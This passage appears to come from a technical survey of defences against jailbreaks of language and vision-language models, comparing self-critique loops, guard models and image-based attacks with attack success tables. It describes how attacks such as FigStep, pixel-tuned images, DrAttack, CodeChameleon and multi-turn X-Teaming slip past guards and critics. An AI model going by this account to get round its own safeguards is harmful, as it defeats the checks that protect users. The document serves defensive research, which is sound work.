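Now suppose the service allows three drafts, each as risky as the first. The critic flags the first draft with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the second then gets through unsafe with probability 0.04. Adding up all three drafts gives:

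0.04 + 0.36 × 0.04 + 0.36² × 0.04 ≈ 0.06

The rate of unsafe answers has risen from 4% to 6%. If the model instead writes one new draft that is unsafe only 5% of the time, and the critic checks it, the rate is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.042, or 4.2%.

| Rule after a flag | Unsafe answer shown | Safe answer shown | Fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | 4.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| Up to three drafts, all equally risky | 6.0% | 89.4% | 4.7% |
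| One safer draft, checked | 4.2% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| One safer draft, unchecked | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0% |

Regeneration makes the service more helpful but not safer. It is nearly as safe as an immediate refusal only if something changes between drafts to make the new one much less risky. The second critique is worth having because, as the last row shows, a single safer draft without it is almost as bad as two riskier ones.

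The 6% figure assumes that every request has the same 40% risk of producing an unsafe draft. But a jailbreak often works either every time or never, so the same average could come from 40% of requests always producing an unsafe draft and the rest never doing so. If the critic's misses are independent, a jailbreak that always works has a 10% chance of getting past the critic with one draft, 19% with two and 27% with three. Allowing three drafts would then let through unsafe answers to 10.8% of all requests. With no limit on rounds, a jailbreak that always works would eventually get past the critic. The limit therefore protects against attackers as well as long delays, and one rewrite is a sensible default.

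If the critic instead always misses the same kinds of harm, retries add less risk, because drafts containing those harms get through the first time anyway. A developer can tell which case applies by generating several drafts for each test attack and recording the critic's verdict on each.

### What changes between the first answer and the second

The model can also give a fixed refusal instead of rewriting its answer. Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025), in *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, put the whole procedure into one prompt. The model answers, scores the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and refuses if the score is above 0. With this method, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model resisted 94% of a set of 720 attack prompts, up from 14% without it.

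They also tried a stricter version, in which the model writes five answers and refuses if any of them is harmful, whereas retrying needs only one draft to pass. In the worked example, with five independent drafts, this rule would let an unsafe answer through just 0.7% of the time but refuse 89% of requests. In practice, the stricter version helped most models and hurt some. Zephyr, another small open model, resisted 80% of the attacks with one answer and 66% with five. The weakness is probably that the model does everything in a single response, so it has to follow longer instructions while under attack, and no outside program enforces the refusal. Khullar and colleagues also found the most lenient judgements in this single-response format.

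A critique adds instructions for the second draft, for example by naming the passage to remove from the nurse's answer. If the model is asked for a new answer without a critique, the answer can differ only through random sampling, and a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the same answer again.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, built a detailed version for teenage users. A small classifier assigns each request to one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use. The model then answers, and detectors check the answer for unsafe content and for refusals, so the loop can also repair over-refusal. If they find either, a rewriting step follows that area's rules on what to remove and what to add, such as supportive guidance. Acceptable answers are left unchanged, and An and colleagues report that this kept conversations more supportive and informative than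 rewriting everything. Because CR4T's detectors are separate modules, its results are evidence for rewriting but not for self-critique.

Rewriting can also make answers more harmful. Aligner is a separate model that corrects another model's answers. In tests by Mia and colleagues, Aligner cut the average success of jailbreaks against Llama from 34% to 4%, but raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 2.5% to 23.8%. This may be because Llama had already refused most of the plain requests and Aligner turned some of the refusals into answers. On Qwen3.5-4B, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests barely changed.

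A good rewrite gives as much help as the policy allows, like the "safe completions" that OpenAI trains its models to write on the first attempt. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the safe-completion model had a similar average safety score and a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. This shows that partial help need not be riskier than refusal, but not that a model can produce a safe completion after a failed draft.

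The remaining option is for the program to keep the part of the draft that passed, discard what came after it, and have the model continue from there. The nurse would still get the opening lines about the maximum daily dose.

### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan and colleagues developed the best-documented method of this kind. Progressive Self-Reflection checks the answer while the model is writing it, without changing the model:

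1. The model writes 32 tokens.
2. The program places the text so far inside a sentence that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful" and stops just before the verdict.
3. The program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
4. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the program removes the check and the model writes the next 32 tokens.
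5. If "harmful" is more likely, the program discards everything after the last point that passed, and the model either tries again from there or gives a safe fallback answer.

If the probabilities were 0.30 for "harmless" and 0.45 for "harmful", the program would backtrack. The model never writes out a critique, so each check takes much less compute than a check in the basic loop. The comparison has no adjustable threshold, but a developer could easily add one, for example by backtracking only when "harmful" is at least twice as likely as "harmless".

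It is less clear what changes after backtracking. The request, including any jailbreak, remains, as does the approved part of the answer. If the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, it may write something different. But the experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token and would repeat the same text from the same starting point. The improvement must therefore come from the fallback answer or from the check's influence on the words that follow. Phan and colleagues show that asking the question does steer the model towards safer continuations.

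The headline result is a fall in attack success from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It comes from HExPHI, a set of harmful requests in which the attacker also supplied the start of the answer, and the checks continued to the end of each answer. The same model did much worse against some other attacks:

| Attack or test | No checks | One check | Eight checks | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
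| HExPHI | 77.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 73.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| Language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |

A single check after 32 tokens achieves most of the gain on HExPHI and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts. This makes sense if the harm is obvious from the start of the answer. DeepInception nests the request inside layers of fiction, so the harmful part can appear late and more checks help. CodeChameleon disguises the request as an encrypted programming task, and most of its attacks succeed even with constant checking because the critic can't flag harm that the model fails to detect.

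Since most requests are harmless, running every check on all of them is wasteful. Phan and colleagues added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations, to predict how many checks a request needs. To train it, they ran the method on harmful and harmless requests and recorded how many checks it took to raise a flag, with zero as the target for harmless requests.

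The probe improved both speed and safety in a test where attackers supplied the first 10 tokens of the answer, a type of attack absent from its training data. With one fixed check per answer, Llama took 4,822 seconds on a set of ordinary summarisation tasks, and 10% of attacks succeeded. With the probe, it took about 4,000 seconds, and 8% succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took 2,752 seconds with the probe, and fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded, while two fixed checks needed nearly 4,220 seconds for the same level of safety. Scores on maths and general knowledge stayed about the same with checks running throughout.

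The probe also reintroduces a weakness of input guards, because it relies on the request and at most the first few tokens of the answer. If it predicts zero checks for a disguised attack, nothing examines the rest of the answer. Checking every answer at least once would be safer. In a later search, checking every 16 tokens balanced safety and speed better than the original interval of 32.

### SafeBehavior and the uncertain cases

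Progressive Self-Reflection chooses between "harmless" and "harmful" at every check. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model revise drafts of intermediate risk. The target model first summarises the intent of the request, and the system refuses immediately if the intent is clearly harmful. Otherwise the model writes a draft, analyses it, and gives it a risk score. With the default settings, the system shows drafts that score below 0.3, refuses those above 0.7, and has the model revise the rest. The revision prompt contains the request, the draft, the policy and the risks found so far, with an instruction to put safety ahead of preserving the answer.

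The scoring prompt allows only five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With these thresholds, a revision happens only at exactly 0.5. Any lower threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5, with the upper one set to match, would lead to the same decisions, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that the setting hardly mattered. The prompt describes 0.5 as a case that "needs human review", but SafeBehavior sends the answer back to the model that gave it that score, then shows the revised answer without checking it again.

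Zhao and colleagues compared SafeBehavior with self-examination, their name for LLM Self Defense. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, both stopped every GCG and DeepInception attack. Papillon, which automatically mutates prompts, succeeded 28% of the time against self-examination and 8% against SafeBehavior. IFSJ, which supplies examples of harmful answers, and PPPI, which disguises the request as a policy file, succeeded 22% and 20% of the time against self-examination but never against SafeBehavior. The gap was widest for Siege, which builds up over several turns and succeeded 96% of the time against self-examination and 14% against SafeBehavior.

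Revision doesn't seem to be the reason. When Zhao and colleagues tested the stages separately, average attack success was 6% with the intent check alone, 3% with draft scoring alone and 10% with revision alone. Combining the intent check and draft scoring brought the average close to 0%, with 1% of Papillon attacks succeeding. The full system, which adds revision, let through 5% of Papillon attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though with 150 harmful scenarios the difference could be due to chance. Any benefit from revision would have to come from more useful answers to borderline requests. The false positive rates can't show this benefit, because self-examination already flagged at most 2% of the harmless requests.

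## Defending against requests that contain images

A nurse could photograph a packet of tablets and ask, "How many of these would be dangerous?" The question doesn't name the drug, so a guard that reads only text has almost no information for classifying the request. Self-critique has an advantage here because it checks the draft response, which will probably name the drug and give a number. But the target model also writes the critique, and adding an image can make its text-based safety training less effective.

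### Where the harm can be

An attacker can put the harmful part of a request in an image and keep the text harmless. FigStep, an attack from 2023, puts a harmful request into a picture as the title of an empty numbered list, and the text only asks the model to fill in the items. Similarly, the text of the test requests in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) asks for the steps of "this activity", and the image shows the activity as a printed phrase, a generated picture or both.

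Other attacks use software that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to make a harmful answer more likely. The result may look like an ordinary photograph.

In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of attack on six older vision-language models. FigStep succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen-VL and 20% of requests to MiniGPT4-7B, while ImgJP, which tunes pixels, succeeded on 8% for Qwen-VL and 63% for MiniGPT4-7B. With a second automated judge, FigStep's figure on Qwen-VL was half as high, but the pattern was the same. Weng and colleagues suspect that the difference depends partly on how well each model understands images. That is plausible for FigStep, which only works on a model that can read the picture, so better vision could make it more effective unless safety training keeps up. A simpler explanation for ImgJP's success on MiniGPT4 is that the attackers tuned its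 images on MiniGPT4 models.

Harm can also come from combining a picture and a text that are each acceptable on their own. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "how do I buy this" next to a photo of several objects. Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means, and even a person might not be able to tell which one that is. Checking the answer avoids much of this problem, because the answer usually has to be about a particular object.

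### Why an image weakens refusals

A vision-language model usually consists of a language model, an encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers, and a connector that converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five of these models on 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need to answer the question. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, while all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it.

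Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-Protector*, found the same effect in the probabilities that models assign to answers. They wrote a harmful and a harmless answer to each question and measured the perplexity of both, which is lower for text that the model assigns a higher probability. When the question was in text, perplexity averaged 1.93 for harmful answers and 1.24 for harmless ones. When the harmful part was in a picture, harmful answers averaged 1.60 and harmless ones 1.99, so the harmful answers were now more likely. Pi and colleagues compare images to a foreign language that safety training never covered.

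Part of the damage may happen when developers add vision to the model by fine-tuning the language model on image tasks. Ye and colleagues explain that this fine-tuning can erase some of the earlier safety training, especially when it changes more of the parameters.

Another explanation is that image inputs can take values far from anything in safety training. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, tested this by replacing each image input with the nearest word, which reduced unsafe answers by 7%. That is a small effect for what they call the main cause, and the replacement also discards some of what the picture shows. Zhao, Li and colleagues provide better support in *Q-MLLM* (2026). They rebuilt a model so that its image inputs came from a fixed set, as words do. Their model stopped 98.4% of jailbreaks on average, but it also rejects pictures that it classifies as toxic, so the fixed set may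 not be the only reason for this result.

More safety training doesn't always make a model harder to attack. When Pi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on about 60,000 requests containing images, each with a harmless answer, the success rate of attacks that combined images and text rose from 61% to 66%.

### Guards that read images

An input guard can check images if it is built from a vision-language model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, works like the text-only Llama Guard but also takes the image as input.

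Meta trained the guard to judge either requests or answers. On Meta's own test set, it caught 62% of harmful requests and 92% of harmful answers, and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests and 2% of harmless answers. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous requests and recommend checking the answer in those cases.

The answer check also held up better than the request check when Chi and colleagues tuned the image's pixels to make the guard output "safe". Changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255 raised the share of harmful requests that passed from 21% to 70%, and the share of harmful answers that passed from 6% to 22%. Even with unlimited changes to the image, only 27% of harmful answers passed, because the guard relied mostly on the answer's text. These figures are close to a worst case, since the simulated attacker had the guard's parameters and, for the answer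 check, the harmful answer too.

*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extended GuardReasoner's written reasoning to images. As before, the guard first learned to reproduce a larger model's reasoning, this time on 123,000 examples of text, images or both. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the examples it kept getting wrong, with the guard producing its own verdicts and receiving a reward for each attempt. To make training harder, they also joined pairs of examples and labelled the result harmful if either half was. This teaches the guard to find a harmful part within mostly harmless content.

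The reward also depends on how long the guard reasons:

reward = (s − 1) / min(l, β)²

Here s is the share of the two verdicts (on the request and on the answer) that are correct, l is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. If both verdicts are correct, the reward is 0 whatever the length. If one is wrong and β is 1, the reward is −2 at half the maximum length and −0.5 at the full length. The guard therefore learns to reason for longer where it tends to make mistakes. A version designed to use fewer tokens sets β to 1/6, and reasoning beyond that length brings no benefit. The 7-billion-parameter guard writes about 208 tokens per verdict. The version with the lower cap writes about 180, and its F1 is roughly one point lower.

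| Guard | F1, text requests | F1, images alone | F1, text with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 78.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 11B | 67.2 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 79.9 | 70.8 | 85.6 |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner scored zero only because they don't accept images. GuardReasoner-VL's lead over Llama Guard 3 Vision is probably inflated, because its training examples came from the same collections as both image tests. It did much worse on attacks it had not trained for. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), GuardReasoner-VL reduced average attack success on three Qwen3-VL models by only 3 to 9 percentage points, and OpenAI's moderation service didn't reduce it at all.

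### Recovering the text for a guard that cannot read images

A developer could instead keep a text-only guard and give it a transcript of the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested this with five guards and two target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They took 100 harmful requests and disguised each in eleven ways, five in text and six as images. The image versions included FigStep, flowcharts, low-contrast writing and a grid that scatters the request among distractions. Their defence has three parts:

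1. The target model transcribes any text in the picture and describes the rest in one sentence.
2. The target model restates the request in plain language without answering it, and the guard judges the restatement.
3. In the strictest version, the guard also judges the transcript from step 1, and the service blocks the request if the guard flags either text.

If the guard passes the request, the target model answers the original version with the picture.

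Without steps 1 and 2, WildGuard and the other text-only guards blocked none of the image requests, because the only text they received was a harmless placeholder. With these steps, which gave them the harmful content in words, they blocked between 67% and 90%.

In another run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues gave the guards the raw transcript to measure how much the transcript itself contributed. The table gives the change in percentage points.

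| Guard | More harmful image requests blocked | More harmless image requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 |

GuardReasoner-VL gained little because it already reads images, and that small gain came with even more wrongly blocked requests. Llama Guard 3 had by far the best trade-off between gains and wrongly blocked requests. WildGuard started this run at 9% on harmful requests, rather than zero, and reached 92%.

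Restating the request in plain language reduced WildGuard's blocking of harmless images from 69% to 48%, but it also reduced the blocking of harmful ones from 92% to 69%. The restatement kept only 40% of the important words in the original request, while the transcript kept about 80%. When WildGuard judged both the transcript and the restatement, it blocked about 95% of the harmful images.

The refusal rates for harmless requests are high, but they don't predict how often the system would refuse requests about ordinary images, such as holiday photos. The test requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 26% of them even without a guard. With WildGuard, the system refused 79% of these requests when they arrived as text and 17% when they arrived as images. Steps 1 and 2 raised the refusal rate for images to 57% and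 lowered the rate for text to 68%. Most of the extra refusals therefore seem to come from WildGuard applying its usual strictness to images for the first time. A developer who finds a guard acceptable on text should still test it on transcripts, because the number of harmless requests refused varies so much between guards.

Recovering the text of images also does little about an attacker who can switch to another disguise. Zhang and colleagues counted a harmful request as answered if any of the eleven versions succeeded. These are the results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with refusals of harmless requests in brackets:

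| Defence | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 77% (48%) | 66% (29%) |
| Guard judges the restatement | 68% (62%) | 78% (33%) |
| Guard judges restatement and transcript | 43% (83%) | 49% (36%) |

With no defence, attackers succeeded on 89% of the requests. Having the target model restate requests made Llama Guard 3 worse because of one text attack, which hides the request in computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these requests in their original form but only 21% after restatement. None of the 30 combinations of guard, target and defence cut attack success to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. The study excludes pixel-tuned images, which may contain no readable request for the model to recover.

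### Using the guard's verdict to guide the answer

Many image requests are hard to classify as safe or unsafe, so a guard could pass them on with instructions. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses a vision-language model such as GPT-5-mini to sort each request into one or more of 45 categories. Each category has a list of what the target model should and shouldn't do, and an action: block, reframe or forward. For hacking, the target model may teach good security practice but not provide an exploit. If a request fits several categories, the strictest action applies. The program then puts the guidance and the action in front of the request and sends everything to the target model.

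The classifier could label the nurse's photo as medical advice, in which case SHIELD would reframe the request by recommending a professional. If the classifier also applied the self-harm label, the action would be "block", and SHIELD would instruct the model to offer support resources instead.

Ren and colleagues tested SHIELD on five sets of attacks. They sorted the responses into harmful answers, irrelevant answers that failed to follow the request, and refusals or safe alternatives. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the first two.

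| Target model | Harmful | Irrelevant | Refused or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% | 15% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% | 25% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% | 21% → 52% |

Harmful answers increased on two of the five models with SHIELD, although Ren and colleagues say that it consistently lowers jailbreak rates. On Llama 3.2 Vision, SHIELD mostly turned irrelevant answers into refusals, which is an improvement, but it also doubled the small share of harmful answers.

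One weakness of SHIELD is that "block" is only an instruction, which a model already under attack may ignore. The program could return a fixed refusal for those categories instead. The detailed guidance also seems to have contributed little to safety. On LLaVA-1.5, a general safety rule reduced harmful answers to 54%, while the category guidance without an action left them at 71%. On Llama 3.2 Vision, the rate was 12% with either. The better argument for SHIELD is that it could give more useful answers to borderline questions, but Ren and colleagues didn't test it on harmless requests.

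### ECSO: answering again without the picture

ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", is a critique-and-regenerate loop for images that Gou and colleagues published in 2024. It needs no training and uses the target model for every step:

1. The model receives the picture and the question and writes a draft.
2. The model receives the picture, the question and the draft, and answers yes or no to whether the draft is harmful. If it answers no, the service shows the draft.
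3. If it answers yes, the model receives the picture and the question again and writes a caption that covers what the question asks about.
4. The model receives the question and the caption, without the picture, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

An ordinary request takes two calls to the model, and a flagged one takes four. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, a picture contains the phrase "hack into someone's bank account", and the model's draft explains how to do it. The caption repeats the phrase as text, and the model then refuses. The method doesn't check the new answer.

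To test the second step, Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half safe and half unsafe. The same model classified over 95% of them correctly, with or without the image. So self-critique can still work when an image has led the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, at least if nobody is attacking the critic.

Gou and colleagues report that ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmless answers from 32.1% to 86.4% on *MM-SafetyBench* requests that combined pictures and text. The 32.1% appears to be a mistake, because the results for the eight individual scenarios average 48.8%, which also fits the gain of 37.6 percentage points that they state elsewhere. That gain is still large, but the average excludes the benchmark's other five scenarios because even text-only models did badly on them, so it covers the cases where ECSO had the best chance of working.

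Gou and colleagues' own test only partly supports their claim that removing the picture is the key to ECSO. On the harmful questions with harmless pictures, about 20% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's original answers were harmless. ECSO raised this to 91.8%, but a version that kept the picture alongside the caption reached 85.6%, so most of the gain there must have come from the caption and the instruction to be harmless. Removing the picture made more difference when the harm was in the picture.

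### What the caption leaves out

The new answer can only use what the caption mentions. Gou and colleagues show a picture of two elephants and a question that depends on where they are. The model answered correctly when a caption written for the question gave their positions, but got the answer wrong when a general caption left them out. Even a caption written for the question may omit something the user needs, such as "500 mg" in small print on the nurse's packet. Colours, layout and fine detail in a medical image would be even harder to describe in a sentence or two.

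This loss affects only the drafts that the critic flags. Across three benchmarks of ordinary image questions, the five models flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their drafts, and overall scores hardly changed. But those benchmarks contain few sensitive questions. A hospital assistant would flag more drafts, often for the users who most need an accurate reading of the image.

### Separate modules that check and rewrite

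MLLM-Protector and ETA also replace unsafe drafts, but both use separate models as critics. In MLLM-Protector, a small classifier checks the draft, and a second language model rewrites it if necessary. The rewriter receives the question and the harmful draft but not the picture. On LLaVA-7B, this reduced the success of attacks that combined pictures and text from 61.1% to 13.1%, but for pornography, success fell only from 53% to 42%. When *MM-SafetyBench* compared the two defences, a safety instruction in the prompt reduced success on pornography to 12% and also worked better overall. A developer should try the instruction first, since it also needs much less compute.

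ETA checks both the image and the target model's draft answer. It compares the image with a list of unsafe subjects using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It checks the draft with a reward model, which scores answers for safety and usefulness. ETA rewrites the draft only if both checks flag a problem. The new answer begins with "As an AI assistant," and the target model proposes five versions of each following sentence. ETA keeps the version that best combines safety and relevance to the image.

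Ding and colleagues compared ETA with ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the share of unsafe answers:

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions about images (SPA-VL) | 46.0% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| *MM-SafetyBench* | 40.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| FigStep | 58.6% | 37.4% | 7.8% |
| FigStep with an attack string in the text | 62.0% | 59.0% | 22.6% |
| Pixel-tuned image with harmful text | 97.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% |

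ECSO barely helped against pixel-tuned images, even though its last step removes the picture and the attack with it. The critic, which receives the same picture, most likely failed to flag the drafts. Hiding the picture from the critic might fix this. Gou and colleagues found that their critic was about as accurate without the picture, but neither team tested such a critic against tuned images.

ETA intervenes only when both of its checks flag a problem, so a harmful draft reaches the user unchanged if the picture looks harmless. It therefore misses cases where the harm comes only from the combination of picture and words.

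Ding and colleagues also found that ECSO added an average of 0.39 seconds per answer, compared with 0.1 seconds for ETA, and attributed ECSO's longer delay to needless rewrites. That explanation doesn't fit well with Gou and colleagues' results, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B flagged only 1.2% of its drafts on one of the same benchmarks. Most of the extra time on that benchmark probably came from the critique, which ECSO runs on every answer.

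### ECSO on newer models

ECSO performed much worse in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study than it had in 2024. Attackers who could choose among the eleven disguises succeeded about as often with ECSO as without it: 86% versus 89% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 95% versus 94% on InternVL3-8B.

This is a harder test than the original one. Five of the disguises contain no picture, so removing pictures can't help against them. ECSO may still have stopped some of the image versions, since a request counted as answered if any one of the eleven versions got through. Zhang and colleagues also corrected their first attempt, which had mistakenly given ECSO's critic the original harmful request instead of the disguised one. A real service would only have the disguised version, so a critic that can't decode it has to recognise the harm from the draft alone.

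## Testing which attacks each defence stops

An input guard reads the request and self-critique reads the draft, so each should stop the attacks whose harm shows in the text it reads. There are four cases:

- The harm shows in the request, as in a plain request for bomb-making advice or a well-known jailbreak template. An input guard should do at least as well as a check on the answer.
- The harm shows only in the answer, because the attacker disguised the request. A check on the answer should do better, provided the answer is in plain language.
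- The harm shows only in the combination, as with the "food flavorings" code for chemical reagents. A check needs both texts.
- The harm shows only across several turns. Any check that reads just the latest message or exchange should fail.

### The same guards in two positions

Wang and colleagues ran the most useful test of these predictions in 2025. They applied Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner both before the target model answered, when each guard read only the request, and afterwards, when each read the request and the answer. A flag in either position led to a fixed refusal, so the study shows where the signs of harm appear but doesn't test self-critique or regeneration.

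The nine attacks included 1,000 jailbreaks that users had shared online and 315 harmful requests in Bengali. GCG, AutoDAN and TAP are familiar from earlier sections. LLM-Fuzzer varies jailbreak templates that people wrote, and DrAttack breaks a harmful request into parts that look innocent. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread the attack over several turns. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024:

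| Attack | No guard | WildGuard before | WildGuard after | GuardReasoner before | GuardReasoner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreaks | 7.8% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| GCG | 13% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 13% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| DrAttack | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Bengali requests | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
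| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Average | 23.7% | 14.3% | 15.8% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The averages barely change with the guard's position, but they depend heavily on individual attacks. X-Teaming alone contributes between two-thirds and three-quarters of each guarded average, and LLM-Fuzzer accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between WildGuard's two positions. Six of the attacks used only 100 harmful instructions, so a gap of two or three percentage points on one of them could be chance.

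The choice of guard mattered more than whether it ran before or after the answer. Llama Guard, the oldest of the three, reduced the average only to 22.7% when it ran before the answer and 22.5% when it ran after.

The pass guardrail rate counts only the guard's own misses, but it isn't a better way to compare guard positions. When the guard runs before the answer, the rate includes requests that the target model then refuses. When the guard runs after the answer, the rate equals the attack success rate in every row, so refusals evidently don't count as passes. On the Bengali requests, WildGuard's pass rate was 79.7% before the answer and 3.5% after it, but the number of harmful answers that got through fell only from 14 to 11.

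Wang and colleagues note that GuardReasoner has the best pass rate when it runs after the answer but the best attack success rate when it runs before it, and suggest that its verdicts after the answer overlap with the target model's own refusals. The definition alone can explain this difference. The number of requests a guard flags can also mislead. In the same Bengali figures, WildGuard flagged about 64 of the 315 requests before the answer, but the 14 harmful answers remained, so it apparently flagged only requests that the model would have handled safely anyway.

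### Harm that shows in the request

Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses so many attacks by itself that it leaves the guards little to do. The contrast between positions is clearer on Vicuna-13B, whose safety training is much weaker:

| Attack on Vicuna-13B | No guard | WildGuard before | WildGuard after | GuardReasoner before | GuardReasoner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreaks | 47.4% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
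| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 1% | 41% | 4% | 48% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 33% | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| Bengali requests | 25.4% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

Screening the request worked better against jailbreak templates than screening at the later position, on both models. The difference on the shared jailbreaks is very unlikely to be chance, because there were 1,000 of them. The difference on LLM-Fuzzer is very large, which is surprising because the later guards could also read the request.

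The most likely reason is that the guard classifies the request when it runs before the answer, and the response when it runs after. A jailbreak template is strong evidence that the request is harmful, but it doesn't establish that the response is. LLM-Fuzzer could also try up to 200 times per goal, which gave it many chances to find a harmful answer that the guard would pass. Rewording a template helps much less when the guard checks requests, because every version still looks like a jailbreak.

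A guard that recognises the form of an attack can block nearly every attack of that form and still be useless against others. Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to override instructions, is an extreme case. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it blocked every shared jailbreak and every LLM-Fuzzer attack, but let through 94% of the DrAttack and TAP requests and all the Bengali ones.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran ten attacks on seven models and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one safety filter. But a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which attacks it will face. Much of the near-perfect detection also came from Prompt Guard, which in their test flagged all the DrAttack requests and at least 94% of the TAP requests on the models with clear results.

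That is almost the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found with the same guard. Prompt Guard has three labels (benign, injection and jailbreak), and the teams may have differed on whether to count "injection" as a detection, which could explain the discrepancy. If so, the higher figures could come with many more false positives. Xin and colleagues say that filters need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

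### Harm that shows only in the answer

The result reverses on DrAttack, where judging the answer worked better than judging the request. Judging the answer cut the attack's success on Vicuna-13B to 9% with WildGuard and 4% with GuardReasoner, compared with 33% and 15% for judging the request. This is as predicted for attacks that hide the purpose of a request, when the target model then spells out that purpose in its answer.

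Xin and colleagues found something similar for CodeChameleon's encrypted requests. With Mistral-7B as the target, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3% of the requests and 36% of the answers, while Llama Guard flagged 43% of the requests and 74% of the answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable either, because the answers include refusals, which contain nothing for an output filter to flag. A low percentage for answers is therefore hard to interpret, but one that is higher than the percentage for requests, as here, is more convincing because refusals can only have lowered it.

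A guard that judges the answer can still miss harmful ones. DrAttack succeeded 67% of the time against the same target, but Llama Guard flagged only 31% of the answers. Even if every flagged answer was harmful, the guard missed more than half of the harmful ones.

Whether a disguised attack gets past an input guard depends on the guard as well as the disguise. In one version of SelfDefend, a second model summarises what the user wants and then judges the summary. This version held DrAttack's success rate to 1% on Vicuna-13B without reading any answer, slightly better than GuardReasoner managed with the answer available. A stronger input guard can therefore catch some attacks that would otherwise be classed as visible only in the answer.

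Unlike the other disguises, translation usually affects the answer as well as the request. On the Bengali requests, WildGuard did about equally badly in both positions, and GuardReasoner about equally well. A guard that is weak in a language can't make up for it by reading more text in that language. Self-critique has the same problem when the draft is in cipher.

### Harm that shows only in the combination

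There is much less evidence about exchanges in which neither the request nor the answer looks harmful on its own. Wang and colleagues gave their later-position guards the request and the answer together, but never the answer alone, so their results can't show how much the request contributed.

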